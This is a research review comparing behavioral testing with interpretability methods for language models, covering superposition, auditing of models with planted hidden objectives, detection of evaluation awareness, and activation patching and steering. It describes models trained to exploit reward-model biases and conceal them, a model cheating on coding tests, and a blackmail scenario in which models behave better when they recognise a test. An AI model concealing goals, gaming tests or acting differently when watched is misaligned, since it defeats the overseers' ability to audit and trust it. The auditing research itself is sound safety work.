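In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) object to the common contrast between "mechanistic" and "behavioral" research on AI. Behavior gives researchers something to explain, and then evidence about which mechanism is responsible. Williams and colleagues recommend going beyond test scores to map a model's unexpected errors and look for behavioral "signatures" of particular algorithms.

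Research on clock arithmetic, in which 8 + 7 is 3, shows how a signature can work. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a small network trained on sums of this kind and found that it places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. On a 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240 degrees and 7 is at 210. They add up to 450 degrees, which is a full turn plus 90, or 3 o'clock.

Later that year Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that similar networks can learn a different algorithm, which uses the point midway between the two numbers. The midpoint of 8 and 7 lies on the same line through the center as the midpoint of 1 and 2, which also add up to 3. This method fails for opposite numbers such as 2 and 8, because their midpoint is the center, which lies on every line through the center. The networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, but still favor the correct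 answer more strongly for some pairs than for others.

Both kinds of network give the right answers, so a test score would not distinguish them. The uneven confidence would distinguish them, but researchers had no reason to look for it until they had found the algorithm inside the network. Krakauer finds this kind of discovery rare in neuroscience. In this case, though, the network was tiny and its makers already knew what it computed.

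### Complete recordings, exact repeats and cheap interventions

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (Olah, 2021) lists advantages that interpretability research has over neuroscience. Researchers can record without noise how every unit responds to millions of images, return to exactly the same units later, and see the strength of every connection. An artificial network also has no counterpart to the chemical signals that the fly simulation missed, which strengthens the reply that internal data can suggest good hypotheses.

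Complete recordings also make one of Krakauer and colleagues' arguments more pressing, because having more patterns makes it harder to tell which ones deserve attention. Jonas and Kording had complete access to the microprocessor and still had this problem.

The case for recording behavior and internal activity at the same time is weaker for language models, because their responses, unlike a mouse's fidgeting, are easy to reproduce. A model usually picks each word partly at random, but a researcher can save the text, run it through the same model again and recover essentially the same activations. One team could therefore test the model's behavior this year, and another could study the activations behind the same responses next year. Whether behavior is studied first matters less, since researchers lose little by starting in the wrong place.

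Laboratories can also study identical copies of a network. Olah notes that he and his collaborators all know one unit in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, as a car detector. But the clock networks show that training a second network on the same task can produce a different algorithm, so a circuit from one network is still only one example. Researchers can respond by comparing several networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which the algorithm stayed much the same across tasks or model sizes while different components carried it out.

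Artificial neural networks are easy to intervene on, which supports the reply that causal claims require changing the system. A drug may spread into neighboring brain tissue, but a researcher can set one activation in an artificial network to zero without directly changing anything else. The result still depends on how the rest of the network responds.

This control also allows a much stricter test of an explanation. Interpretability researchers found units in InceptionV1 that seemed to detect curves, and tested them on drawn curves at different angles. They then built a replacement circuit with hand-chosen weights, and it reproduced the main findings. This meets a standard much like Krakauer and colleagues' test of instructing a robot. It favors the claim about explanation, because building a working replacement takes far more knowledge than showing that the original units matter.

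### A known training process

A network's developers know what data they used and what they trained it to do, whereas biologists have to infer how evolution and experience shaped an animal. This knowledge could weaken the argument for studying behavior first, because knowing the training goal may already be enough to answer Marr's question about what the system computes and why.

The training goal is specific enough for the clock networks, but "predict the next word" is too general for a language model. Recalling a capital, adding two numbers and imitating a liar can all help with that goal, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Similarly, it is true that owls evolved to survive, but we can't learn from this that they compare the arrival times of sounds.

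Networks also learn shortcuts their developers didn't intend. Vilas and colleagues describe a network that can tell cats and dogs from inanimate objects. It may have learned a general representation of animals, or it may rely on the backgrounds that usually appear in pictures of them. A behavioral experiment that presents animals against unusual backgrounds would help determine which. Researchers who know how a network was trained can get ideas about which shortcuts to test for, but they still need to run the test.

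Knowing the training process also does not explain how a circuit arose. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), interpretability researchers have mostly described the mechanisms that networks learn, and much work remains on how and why those mechanisms form.

### No natural habitat and no end of inputs

A language model has no obvious equivalent of the native habitat that Krakauer and colleagues use to define behavior. Its habitat could be the text it learned from or its conversations with users. The conversations are closer to what Vilas and colleagues mean by naturalistic conditions for testing, but users' requests keep changing.

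The habitat test would also exclude some of the responses that matter most. If one person finds a strange string of words that makes a model give dangerous instructions, a developer would have to fix the problem, even though nobody would normally type that string and Krakauer and colleagues might call the result a mere stimulus response. The lack of a habitat weakens the behavior-first argument in its original form, because researchers cannot use survival to decide which behaviors to analyze first.

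The range of possible inputs is a further difficulty. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 words and parts of words, the number of possible prompts that are 20 items long is 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴. Most are nonsense, but no behavioral study could cover even the sensible ones. Random sampling helps only with common failures. Suppose a model fails on 3 prompts in every 1,000. The chance that it passes a test of 1,000 random prompts without a single failure is

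(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

So about one such model in 20 would look flawless, yet it would fail on about 3,000 of a million similar prompts. Mineault and colleagues add that behavioral checks can find only the problems that the checkers think of. This strengthens the reply that internal data can suggest what behavior to look for.

Recording activations does not fully avoid the difficulty, because activations exist only for prompts that someone has run. The weights do not depend on the prompt, so a researcher could in principle find a mechanism in them that no test has yet triggered. This is much harder in a large model than in a clock network.

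A language model may also recognize that it is being tested and respond differently than it would to a real user. Even a careful behavioral analysis would then describe only how the model acts during tests. This is another reason to examine the model's internals, although researchers would still need to compare its behavior in tests and in ordinary use to know whether recognizing the test changed its responses.

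### Units with several functions

Looking inside a network would be easier if each unit responded to a single concept. Mineault and colleagues report estimates that between 0 and 35 percent of the units in language models do, depending on the model and the criterion. One proposed reason that most units do not is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in the space of unit activations.

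For example, two units can represent three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

| Feature | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| France | 1 | 0 |
| Football | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Cooking | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The next layer measures how strongly a feature is present by multiplying each activation by the feature's number for that unit and adding the results. When a text is only about France, the activations are 1 and 0. The score for France is 1 and the other two scores are −0.5, which the network can treat as zero. When a text is about both France and football, the activations are 0.5 and 0.87, and each of the two features scores only about 0.5. The arrangement therefore works best when the features rarely occur together.

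If a researcher silences the first unit, the score for France falls to 0, and the scores for football and cooking fall from 1 to about 0.75. The unit helps represent all three features, so calling it the France unit would be misleading.

Researchers often try to separate such features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. They don't have to supply the list in advance, which should appeal to anyone who shares Buzsáki's distrust of inherited terms. But the results depend on the settings they choose. With a longer list, a single "France" feature may split into one for French food and one for French politics. Hu and colleagues also report that independently trained sparse autoencoders can learn different individual features, even when the larger sets of directions they cover are reproducible.

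MoSeq's syllables have the same limitation. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct set of parts. They think researchers should judge a way of dividing a network by how well it serves a purpose, such as predicting or controlling the network's output. The purpose usually concerns something the network does, so the mismatch between units and functions strengthens the claim about interpretation but has little bearing on whether behavioral work should come first.

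### Does complete access make behavioral concepts unnecessary?

In their 2023 paper "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying", Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe to predict from a language model's activations whether a statement was true. But as Williams and colleagues point out, a false statement may be a joke, a line of fiction or a mistake rather than a lie. On the usual philosophical definition, lying requires asserting something one does not believe. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argued that information about truth doesn't count as a belief unless the model uses it, and found that existing probes often failed on new kinds of statements.

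Azaria and Mitchell's claim resembles the one about mirror neurons, and better recordings would not have prevented either mistake. Azaria and Mitchell could read any activations they wanted, but to support the claim about lying in their title, they would have needed to separate lying from error. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark later addressed part of the criticism by building new sets of statements and testing whether changing the activations changed the model's answers.

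Hu and colleagues describe a similar gap in research on human vision. Scientists can tell what category of object a person is looking at from activity in many parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorize the object. A recording of the whole brain would contain both kinds of signal, and researchers would still need the person's responses to tell them apart. In an artificial network, researchers can also remove the information, but they usually judge the effect by the change in the network's output.

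Complete access refutes the strictest version of the claim about interpretation, that the necessary concepts can come only from behavioral work. Nanda and colleagues explained their clock network with angles and circles, which they took from mathematics. But they had to know that the network was adding, and a description of what the system does is still necessary. Describing clock arithmetic takes one sentence, because the researchers chose the task. Lying is harder to describe, because researchers would have to establish what a model believes and intends, and philosophers still disagree about whether models have beliefs or intentions.

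## Can looking inside a language model reveal behavior that testing missed?

Researchers need an account of what a model believes to test whether it lies, but they only need to think of asking about drinks to show that it recommends bottled water too often. Data from inside the model might give them that kind of idea, much as the fly's wiring suggested that the Ir94e neurons suppress feeding.

The three conditions used for brains are that the internal finding came first, the hypothesis was new, and a behavioral experiment supported it. For language models, the second condition needs a change, because much of the evidence comes from models in which researchers planted a behavior and so already knew about it. In those cases, the hypothesis only has to be new to the auditor, the person or program searching for the behavior.

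### A hidden objective

Developers often train language models using a reward model, a second program that scores their answers. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams who knew nothing about this then had to find out what was wrong with the model.

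Three teams found the model's secret objective. They could examine the model's internals and search its training data, which included invented documents about the biases. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, and it did not find the objective. The successful teams could have learned the objective by reading those documents, and they also used prompts designed to trip the model up. The experiment therefore shows that prompting was not enough for one team, but not how much the internal analysis contributed.

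People can play this game only once, because afterward they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, gave the same model to AI agents that they could restart as often as they liked. A single agent found the objective in 13 percent of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on an early idea, but running many in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 percent. The researchers concluded that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to winning.

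One of their published examples fits what supporters of the reply have in mind. An interpretability tool led the agent to suspect that the model recommends bottled water too often, and the agent then tested the model's answers and found that it did. The example meets the conditions, although the researchers chose it because the agent succeeded.

Results from a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, give some idea of what internal data can reveal alone. The tool consists of two language models. One describes a set of activations in words, the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description, and training rewards both for accurate reconstructions. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), agents with this tool can work out what is wrong with a deliberately misaligned model even without its training data. Dubach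 (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, puts their success rate at 12 to 15 percent, four to five times that of the baselines. So internal data can lead an auditor to a hidden behavior, but usually doesn't. Dubach also points out that the descriptions get some of their style from text used at the start of training, which another Claude model wrote when asked to imagine a model's thoughts. An auditor therefore can't treat a fluent description as a transcript of the model's thoughts and still has to check it against what the model does.

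### Internal tools against better prompts

The failure of one team limited to prompts is weak evidence about prompting in general, because some ways of prompting work much better than others. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 sets of tools on 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's interests, and further training had taught it not to confess. An AI agent could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. The agent then listed ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

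Three of the tools need only the model's output. Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. User sampling makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own. Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, outside any conversation. These tools barely changed the results when the agent had to think up the inputs itself, but they helped a great deal when a second model generated many varied inputs for it.

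| Extra tool | Planted behavior found |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Text completion with generated inputs | 58.0% |
| User sampling with generated inputs | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with generated inputs | 51.6% |
| Summaries of earlier automated tests | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

Steering toward honesty did so badly because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false admissions. The other internal tools did better. On the models easiest to audit, the five internal tools together raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On the models with the strongest training against confession, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

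In one case, an internal tool helped an agent find a behavior that it usually missed by chatting alone. Some models argued against proposals to regulate AI, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs when it could only chat, and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which displayed features related to AI governance and criticism of government. But two prompting methods, prefilling and text completion with generated inputs, were more reliable. The agent found the behavior in 15 runs with each.

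Testing also revealed behavior that none of the internal tools helped the agent discover. Some models gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic. User sampling exposed this in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had planted the behavior, because the models wrote messages from imaginary users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

An accurate clue can also fail to reveal the behavior. One planted behavior was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder displayed a feature for the input and output format of competitive programming problems, which was very close to the planted behavior. The agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code. They had no idea what a model might do wrong with such a problem, and that has to come from knowledge of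 how programmers and models cheat. This supports the claim about interpretation.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, made a similar comparison with facts instead of habits. They trained some models to give hints about a secret word, some to follow a coded instruction, and some to answer as if they knew the user's gender. All of them denied or withheld the secret when asked. A smaller model then tried to guess it. When the models were asked for the secret directly, prefilling and user sampling let the smaller model recover the instruction or the gender more than 90 percent of the time. Internal methods also helped with these two secrets, but less, and almost no method worked on the secret word.

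The researchers suggest that the internal results were weaker because a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so there may be nothing in its activations to find. Internal readings did improve the guesses when ordinary questions required the model to use its secret. The same readings from the model before it was trained on the secret generally did not help, which is good evidence that the later readings picked up the secret itself. To use these methods well, an auditor therefore needs to know something about the model's behavior, namely which prompts will make it use what it is hiding.

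The percentages in these studies are not comparable because success is defined differently in each. The main measure in an earlier study of secret words, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), is whether at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If each attempt has a 20 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, that measure gives 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. Only comparisons within a study mean much, and in both studies the best prompting methods beat the best internal ones.

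That result favors testing, but it does not necessarily support the behavior-first argument, because none of these techniques requires a theory of the task. They produce a wide variety of output, and the agent has to notice what is odd.

### Names a model knows

Planted behaviors are convenient because someone knows the right answer, but a behavior that nobody planted would make a stronger case for the reply. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the circuits that control whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, answers a question about a person or declines.

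They found that the model declines to answer by default. One circuit treats any name as unfamiliar and pushes the model toward saying that it doesn't know. Features that respond to names the model knows inhibit this circuit. A question about Michael Jordan activates these features, so the model answers that he played basketball. A question about Michael Batkin, an invented person, doesn't activate them, so the model declines to answer.

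The arrangement has a weakness, because recognizing a name is not the same as knowing the fact in question. Let *p* be the probability that a name switches off the refusal and *q* the probability that the model knows the answer. If it always makes something up when it neither refuses nor knows, the chance of an invented answer is

*p*(1 − *q*)

If *p* is 0.99 and *q* is 0.98 for a very famous person, the chance of an invented answer is about 2 percent. For an unknown person, with *p* at 0.05 and *q* at 0, it is 5 percent. For a moderately famous person, with *p* at 0.7 and *q* at 0.3, it is 49 percent. The circuit therefore implies that the model will invent answers most often about moderately famous people. Someone who had not seen the circuit might reasonably have guessed that invented answers become more common the less famous the person is.

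In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, and it named a famous one by other people. When they switched on the known-name features during the question about Michael Batkin, the model made up a sport for him.

This comes close to meeting the conditions. The internal finding explained when a familiar fault should occur, and the model's answers were consistent with it. But a few well-chosen prompts are weaker evidence than a count, so the prediction should be tested on many more. A researcher could do this without access to the model's internals by ranking several hundred people by how often their names appear in print, asking the model the same question about each, and checking whether invented answers peak in the middle of the ranking.

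A model's output can also hint at whether a name is familiar to it. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* reports a small test in which a Google model had to continue the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model gave "basketball" a probability of 72.8 percent. When the name was Michael Batkin, its top choice was "golf", at only 12.1 percent. Someone who saw these probabilities could guess which name was familiar to the model, but the probabilities would not show why a model that can decline to answer sometimes fails to.

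### Models that recognize a test

Developers invent dangerous situations to try to find out what models would do in them. In one, an AI assistant reads a company's email and learns that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut the assistant down that day. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, examined what happened inside the model in this scenario. Their method, the Jacobian lens, translates activations into words that the model is inclined to say, now or later. If **h**ₗ stands for the activations at layer *l* and **h**ₙ for those at the last layer, the lens for layer *l* is

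*J*ₗ = average of ∂**h**ₙ / ∂**h**ₗ

The fraction describes how much a small change at layer *l* alters the last layer. The researchers averaged it over a thousand texts, then used the model's own final step to turn the result into a score for each word. If strengthening a direction raises the final score of "fake" by 3 in one text and by 1 in another, the lens records an average effect of 2. Averaging shows which words a direction generally makes the model more likely to produce, rather than its effect in a single text.

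As the model read the emails about the affair, the lens displayed words such as "leverage" and "scandal". It also displayed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues then removed the directions for 28 such words and word fragments. In 71 percent of unmodified runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. Removing the directions reduced this to 3 percent, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7 percent).

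The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the true rate without the change were as high as 1.7 percent, there would be only about a 5 percent chance of seeing no blackmail in 180 independent runs. But runs that share a prompt are not fully independent, and there were only six prompts. In most of the altered runs the model still refused, usually on the grounds that blackmail was wrong.

So an internal intervention exposed something the behavioral test had missed. But anyone who read the model's reasoning already had grounds to distrust the perfect score, without any internal data. In most runs, the unaltered model wrote that it was being tested, and earlier studies had found that models behave better when they recognize a test. The intervention was still valuable because it measured an effect that readers could only suspect. It is harder to say how closely the altered model resembles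 Sonnet 4.5 in a real crisis, since a model that cannot represent "fake" may also be worse at doubting a suspicious email.

Looking inside a model is more important when its output doesn't show that it has recognized a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) defines unverbalized evaluation awareness as an internal state that reflects recognition of a test but doesn't cause the model to acknowledge it in writing. Anthropic found such cases using natural language autoencoders when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Dubach reports signs of test recognition in 26 percent of transcripts from SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, and in under 1 percent of real conversations with Claude.

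Researchers can't confirm a silent state by reading what the model wrote, so they have to compare one internal method with another. Gurnee and colleagues examined about 94,000 points at which Opus 4.6 began to reply, 198 of which the autoencoder method had flagged as silent recognition. They used the Jacobian lens to score the flagged points and a sample of the rest. A randomly chosen flagged point scored higher than a randomly chosen unflagged one 85 percent of the time. (This is the same statistic as the choice probability in the monkey experiments.) The agreement is encouraging, but silent recognition is so rare that the score would be a poor detector. A threshold that caught 80 percent of the flagged points might also catch about 25 percent of the others, which would mean about 160 correct detections and more than 23,000 false ones.

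The score is more useful for judging a whole test than a single reply. Of 16 evaluations, 12 scored higher on average than real programming sessions, and 10 scored higher than real conversations. When researchers rewrote test prompts to look more like ordinary use, the score fell on all 11 sets of prompts they tried, and the drop was clear on eight. A developer could use the score to find tests that register as artificial in a model, fix them, and then return to observing the model's behavior. The internal data would improve the behavioral experiment without suggesting any particular misbehavior.

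Researchers have also tried to link a model's unspoken recognition of a test to what it says. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 models toward an internal direction for evaluation made them say more often that they were being tested, though the size of the increase varied between models. The direction therefore has some influence on what they say, even though a model can have the representation and stay silent. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model trained to print a section sign whenever it recognizes a test, while avoiding any ordinary phrase that would admit it. The sign provides a label for checking an internal detector, but it also makes the model different from the ones that cause concern, which print no such sign.

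### Predictions that came from the inside

Gurnee and colleagues think the directions their lens finds are a small set of representations that a model uses both to put things into words and to reason silently. They compare this set to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe underlies conscious thought. They tested two of their theory's predictions about behavior.

One prediction concerns the difference between saying a word and avoiding it. People can say a suggested word without being aware of the suggestion, so psychologists treat the ability to avoid the word deliberately as a sign of awareness. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 sentences that implied something without naming it. For example, one described a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and the model was asked to name either the country or a different one. After the researchers removed the direction for "France"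 from the earlier workspace layers, the model could still name France, but it was about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid it. The result held across 63 items. The prediction is a good one, but it relied on a distinction that psychologists had worked out with people, so it supports the claim about interpretation as much as it counts against the claim about order.

The other, more surprising prediction is that if a model reasons with representations of things it might say, changing what it would say if interrupted should also change what it does when nobody interrupts. The researchers took partly finished tasks, added a question that asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop and reflect, and trained it to reply with a short reflection on honesty and other principles. They did not train it on the tasks, and they then tested it without any interruption.

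In one test, the model had to summarize work in which an agent failed to find a software bug and planted one. In the other, it played a professional whose instructions contained a hidden directive to deceive. An AI grader scored dishonesty from 0 to 1, and the researchers repeated both tests after removing directions for words like "ethical" and "truth".

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
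| Planted bug | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Planted bug, directions removed | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden directive | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Hidden directive, directions removed | 0.48 | 0.23 |

Training made the model much more honest about both the planted bug and the hidden directive. Any training on text about honesty might do the same, whatever the theory. Removing the directions gives fairly good evidence against this explanation for the planted bug, because the trained model's advantage shrinks from 0.18 to 0.03. The evidence is weak for the hidden directive, where the advantage only falls from 0.33 to 0.25, so about three-quarters of the improvement doesn't depend on those directions.

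This is still the best example of an internal finding that led to a new hypothesis about a language model's behavior, though the hypothesis was about how training would change the model, not about a fault that testers had missed. Apart from this experiment and the known-name circuit, the work on models without planted behavior mostly explains behavior that people had already noticed. In one audit, for instance, Claude Opus 4.5 ignored some alarming search results and reported invented ones. Researchers looked inside the model because this answer was strange, and found that the lens displayed "fake" and "injection" as the model read the alarming results, which suggests that it had taken them for a trick.

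### Planted and natural behaviors

When researchers did find a hidden behavior by looking inside a model, as with bottled water and AI regulation, someone had usually planted it. Planted behaviors can give misleading results, as Cywiński and colleagues found. In an earlier draft of their work, internal methods seemed extremely good at finding the secret word, but this was because they had trained the models on very few examples, which biased the activations toward the secret even when it was irrelevant. To correct this, they added at least ten times as many unrelated examples.

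Planting behaviors can also make prompting look more effective than it is. Sheshadri and colleagues planted some behaviors by training a model on documents that described them, and text completion with generated inputs then found up to 87 percent of them. A model trained on such documents readily produces similar text, so the auditor is partly recovering the training data. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), audits based on prompts alone were more successful when a model talked about its planted bias more often, with a correlation of 0.79. When a behavior arises by accident, there are no training documents describing it, so the model may not talk about it.

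When Sheshadri and colleagues instead trained models on sample conversations and strongly penalized confessions, 9 of 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows whether natural misbehavior is more like the behavior planted in these models or in the easy ones. A tool that fails on planted behaviors probably can't be relied on for natural ones, but success is much weaker evidence that it will work elsewhere.

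When Gurnee and colleagues applied their lens to the model with the planted hidden objective, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even for a question about multiplication. Neither word appeared in a normal model. But they knew which words to look for, and an auditor who didn't might have overlooked them in a list with "chat", "assistant" and "bot".

They also studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and then misbehaved in other ways it hadn't been trained to. The lens displayed "fake", "trick" and "secretly" as the model began to answer ordinary programming requests. They interpret these words as a sign of deceptive intent. Yet many of the words already appeared when the model had been trained only on documents about cheating, and not yet on the programming tasks. At that stage, they could reflect the subject of the documents. A researcher would have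 to compare how strongly the words appear on each task with whether the model then cheats on it to find out if they predict cheating.

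## What do internal interventions add to behavioral experiments on language models?

Even if "fake" and "trick" appeared most strongly on the tasks where the model then cheats, this would only be a correlation, like the one between LIP activity and a monkey's choices. To find out whether the representations behind those words contribute to the cheating, a researcher would have to change them and see whether the model cheats less. Language models are well suited to testing the reply that causal claims require intervention, because researchers can intervene on either the activations or the prompt.

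### A worked example of activation patching

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, illustrates activation patching with two landmarks. In the normal run, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and in the altered run, it completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The patched run uses the Colosseum prompt but replaces the activations at one layer and one position in the text with those from the normal run.

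Before a model picks its next word, it gives every candidate a score. Researchers often measure the effect of a patch by the difference between the scores of two answers, as in *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025). With invented numbers, the three runs might look like this:

| Run | Score for "Paris" | Score for "Rome" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
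| Normal | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Altered | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| Patched | 7 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

The altered prompt lowered the difference by 6, from 4 to −2, and the patch raised it again by 4.5. The share restored is therefore

(2.5 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 4.5 / 6 = 75 percent

Each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7. In the altered run, "Rome" is about 7 times as likely as "Paris", and in the patched run "Paris" is about 12 times as likely as "Rome".

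The share recovered depends on the measure. The score for "Paris" alone recovers only 2 of the 4 points it lost, or 50 percent, because part of the effect came from a lower score for "Rome". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that results can vary with the measure and method, so a researcher should choose the measure before the experiment.

*PatchLens* describes an activation that shifts the answer in this way as causally sufficient for the behavior in the context of the other prompt. In the example, the copied activations carry enough of the difference between the two prompts to change the model's answer. This does not show that the model stores the Eiffel Tower's location there. Copying the activations for the landmark's whole name at the first layer would restore the full difference, but only because it is equivalent to replacing the landmark's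 name in the prompt. The comparison also can't show how the model determines that the answer should be a city, since both prompts require one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) accordingly gives as much attention to what patching results are evidence for as to how to obtain them.

### Where patching can mislead

*PatchLens* also concludes that if copying a component into the altered run doesn't change the output, the relevant information is elsewhere in the network. But suppose the model outputs "Paris" only when two components both carry information about the Eiffel Tower. Copying either one alone would change nothing, although each carries the information.

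Now suppose that either component alone is enough to produce "Paris". Copying one into the altered run would restore "Paris". But if the researcher instead replaced one component in the normal run with its altered version, the other would still produce "Paris", and neither would seem to matter. Removing only the frontal eye field or only the superior colliculus can mislead in the same way. Researchers can guard against both mistakes by patching in both directions and by patching components together.

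Other parts of a network may also respond to the change. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that when they disabled one layer of a language model, a later layer often made up for part of the loss, which they called the Hydra effect. Monkeys needed hundreds of trials to compensate for a silenced LIP, so experimenters could see the deficit before it faded, whereas a network compensates within a single run, with its weights fixed. But in a network, unlike in a monkey, researchers can hold the later layer at its original activations to measure the loss without compensation. They can also change the signal along a single connection, which the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) calls path patching and which is also impossible in a monkey.

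The replacement activations may also be ones the model never produces. According to the review, researchers may replace activations with zeros, averages, random values or values from another input. If a unit's activation is always between 4 and 6, setting it to zero gives the next layer a value it never received in training, and the output may change for that reason alone. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* gives tentative evidence that some methods push models into abnormal behavior, and recommends creating the other input by swapping words in the original prompt for similar ones.

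The Eiffel Tower example follows this advice, but its third run still combines Eiffel Tower activations in one place with Colosseum activations in others, which no ordinary prompt would produce. Jazayeri and Afraz's plan to keep interventions within natural patterns of brain activity has the same weakness. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a checklist for reviewers of patching studies. They would confirm that the altered input is normal and measurably changes behavior, repeat the experiment with other prompts and measures, and look for redundant components.

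Even a sound patching result may be a poor guide to which weights to edit. Researchers used to support a claim about where a model stores a fact by editing the weights there and checking that the model's answer changed. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues pointed out that a successful edit does not show that the location is necessary or the best one to edit. They could also change a fact by editing other layers, and patching results were almost no help in choosing the best layer. This can happen because patching tests where information about a particular prompt has an effect, while an edit only has to override that information somewhere.

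### Steering compared with prompting

Steering has a similar gap between finding a representation and using it. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of getting two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, to bring 500 different concepts into their answers. A typical concept was the Golden Gate Bridge. An AI judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean

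3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*)

where *c*, *i* and *f* are the three ratings. An answer with ratings of 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5, but a zero on any rating makes the whole score zero. A model that writes only about bridges therefore gets no credit if it ignores the question.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in a text. On that test, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

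| Method | Detecting the concept | Steering toward it (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting controlled the models best, and its lead over steering was larger in the bigger model. Stronger steering also made the models worse at following instructions. The finding most relevant to the dispute about causes is that a probe detected concepts almost perfectly, but adding its direction to the activations had very little useful effect on what the models wrote. Activations can therefore contain clear information about a concept in a direction that is of little use for producing it, and researchers have to intervene to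 find this out. Katz and colleagues found much the same in LIP.

Wu and colleagues attribute the poor results for sparse autoencoders partly to inaccurate labels generated by another program. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested this explanation in *Steering LLMs?*. They matched features to the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. For several of the websites, steering scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though still below prompting. The comparison with LoRA is generous to steering because the LoRA score came from *AxBench*'s original concepts. Tags like "baseball" may be easier, since prompting scores rose with them too.

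Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to a model and doubt that it will be useful in products. They also consider the comparison with prompting a little unfair, since developers train models to follow prompts. But they think researchers can use steering to test whether a feature is labeled correctly. A feature labeled "baseball" may respond to posts about baseball only because of some quirk in the posts. If strengthening the feature makes the model write about baseball, the label is more believable. Prompting the model to write about baseball can't test the label, however well the prompt works.

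### Changing the prompt is an intervention

A researcher who varies a prompt is already intervening, just like one who varies the sounds an animal hears. Prompts are also easy to control, because researchers can run the same model a thousand times with each version, and no run leaves a memory that affects the next. But a change of wording can alter more than they intended.

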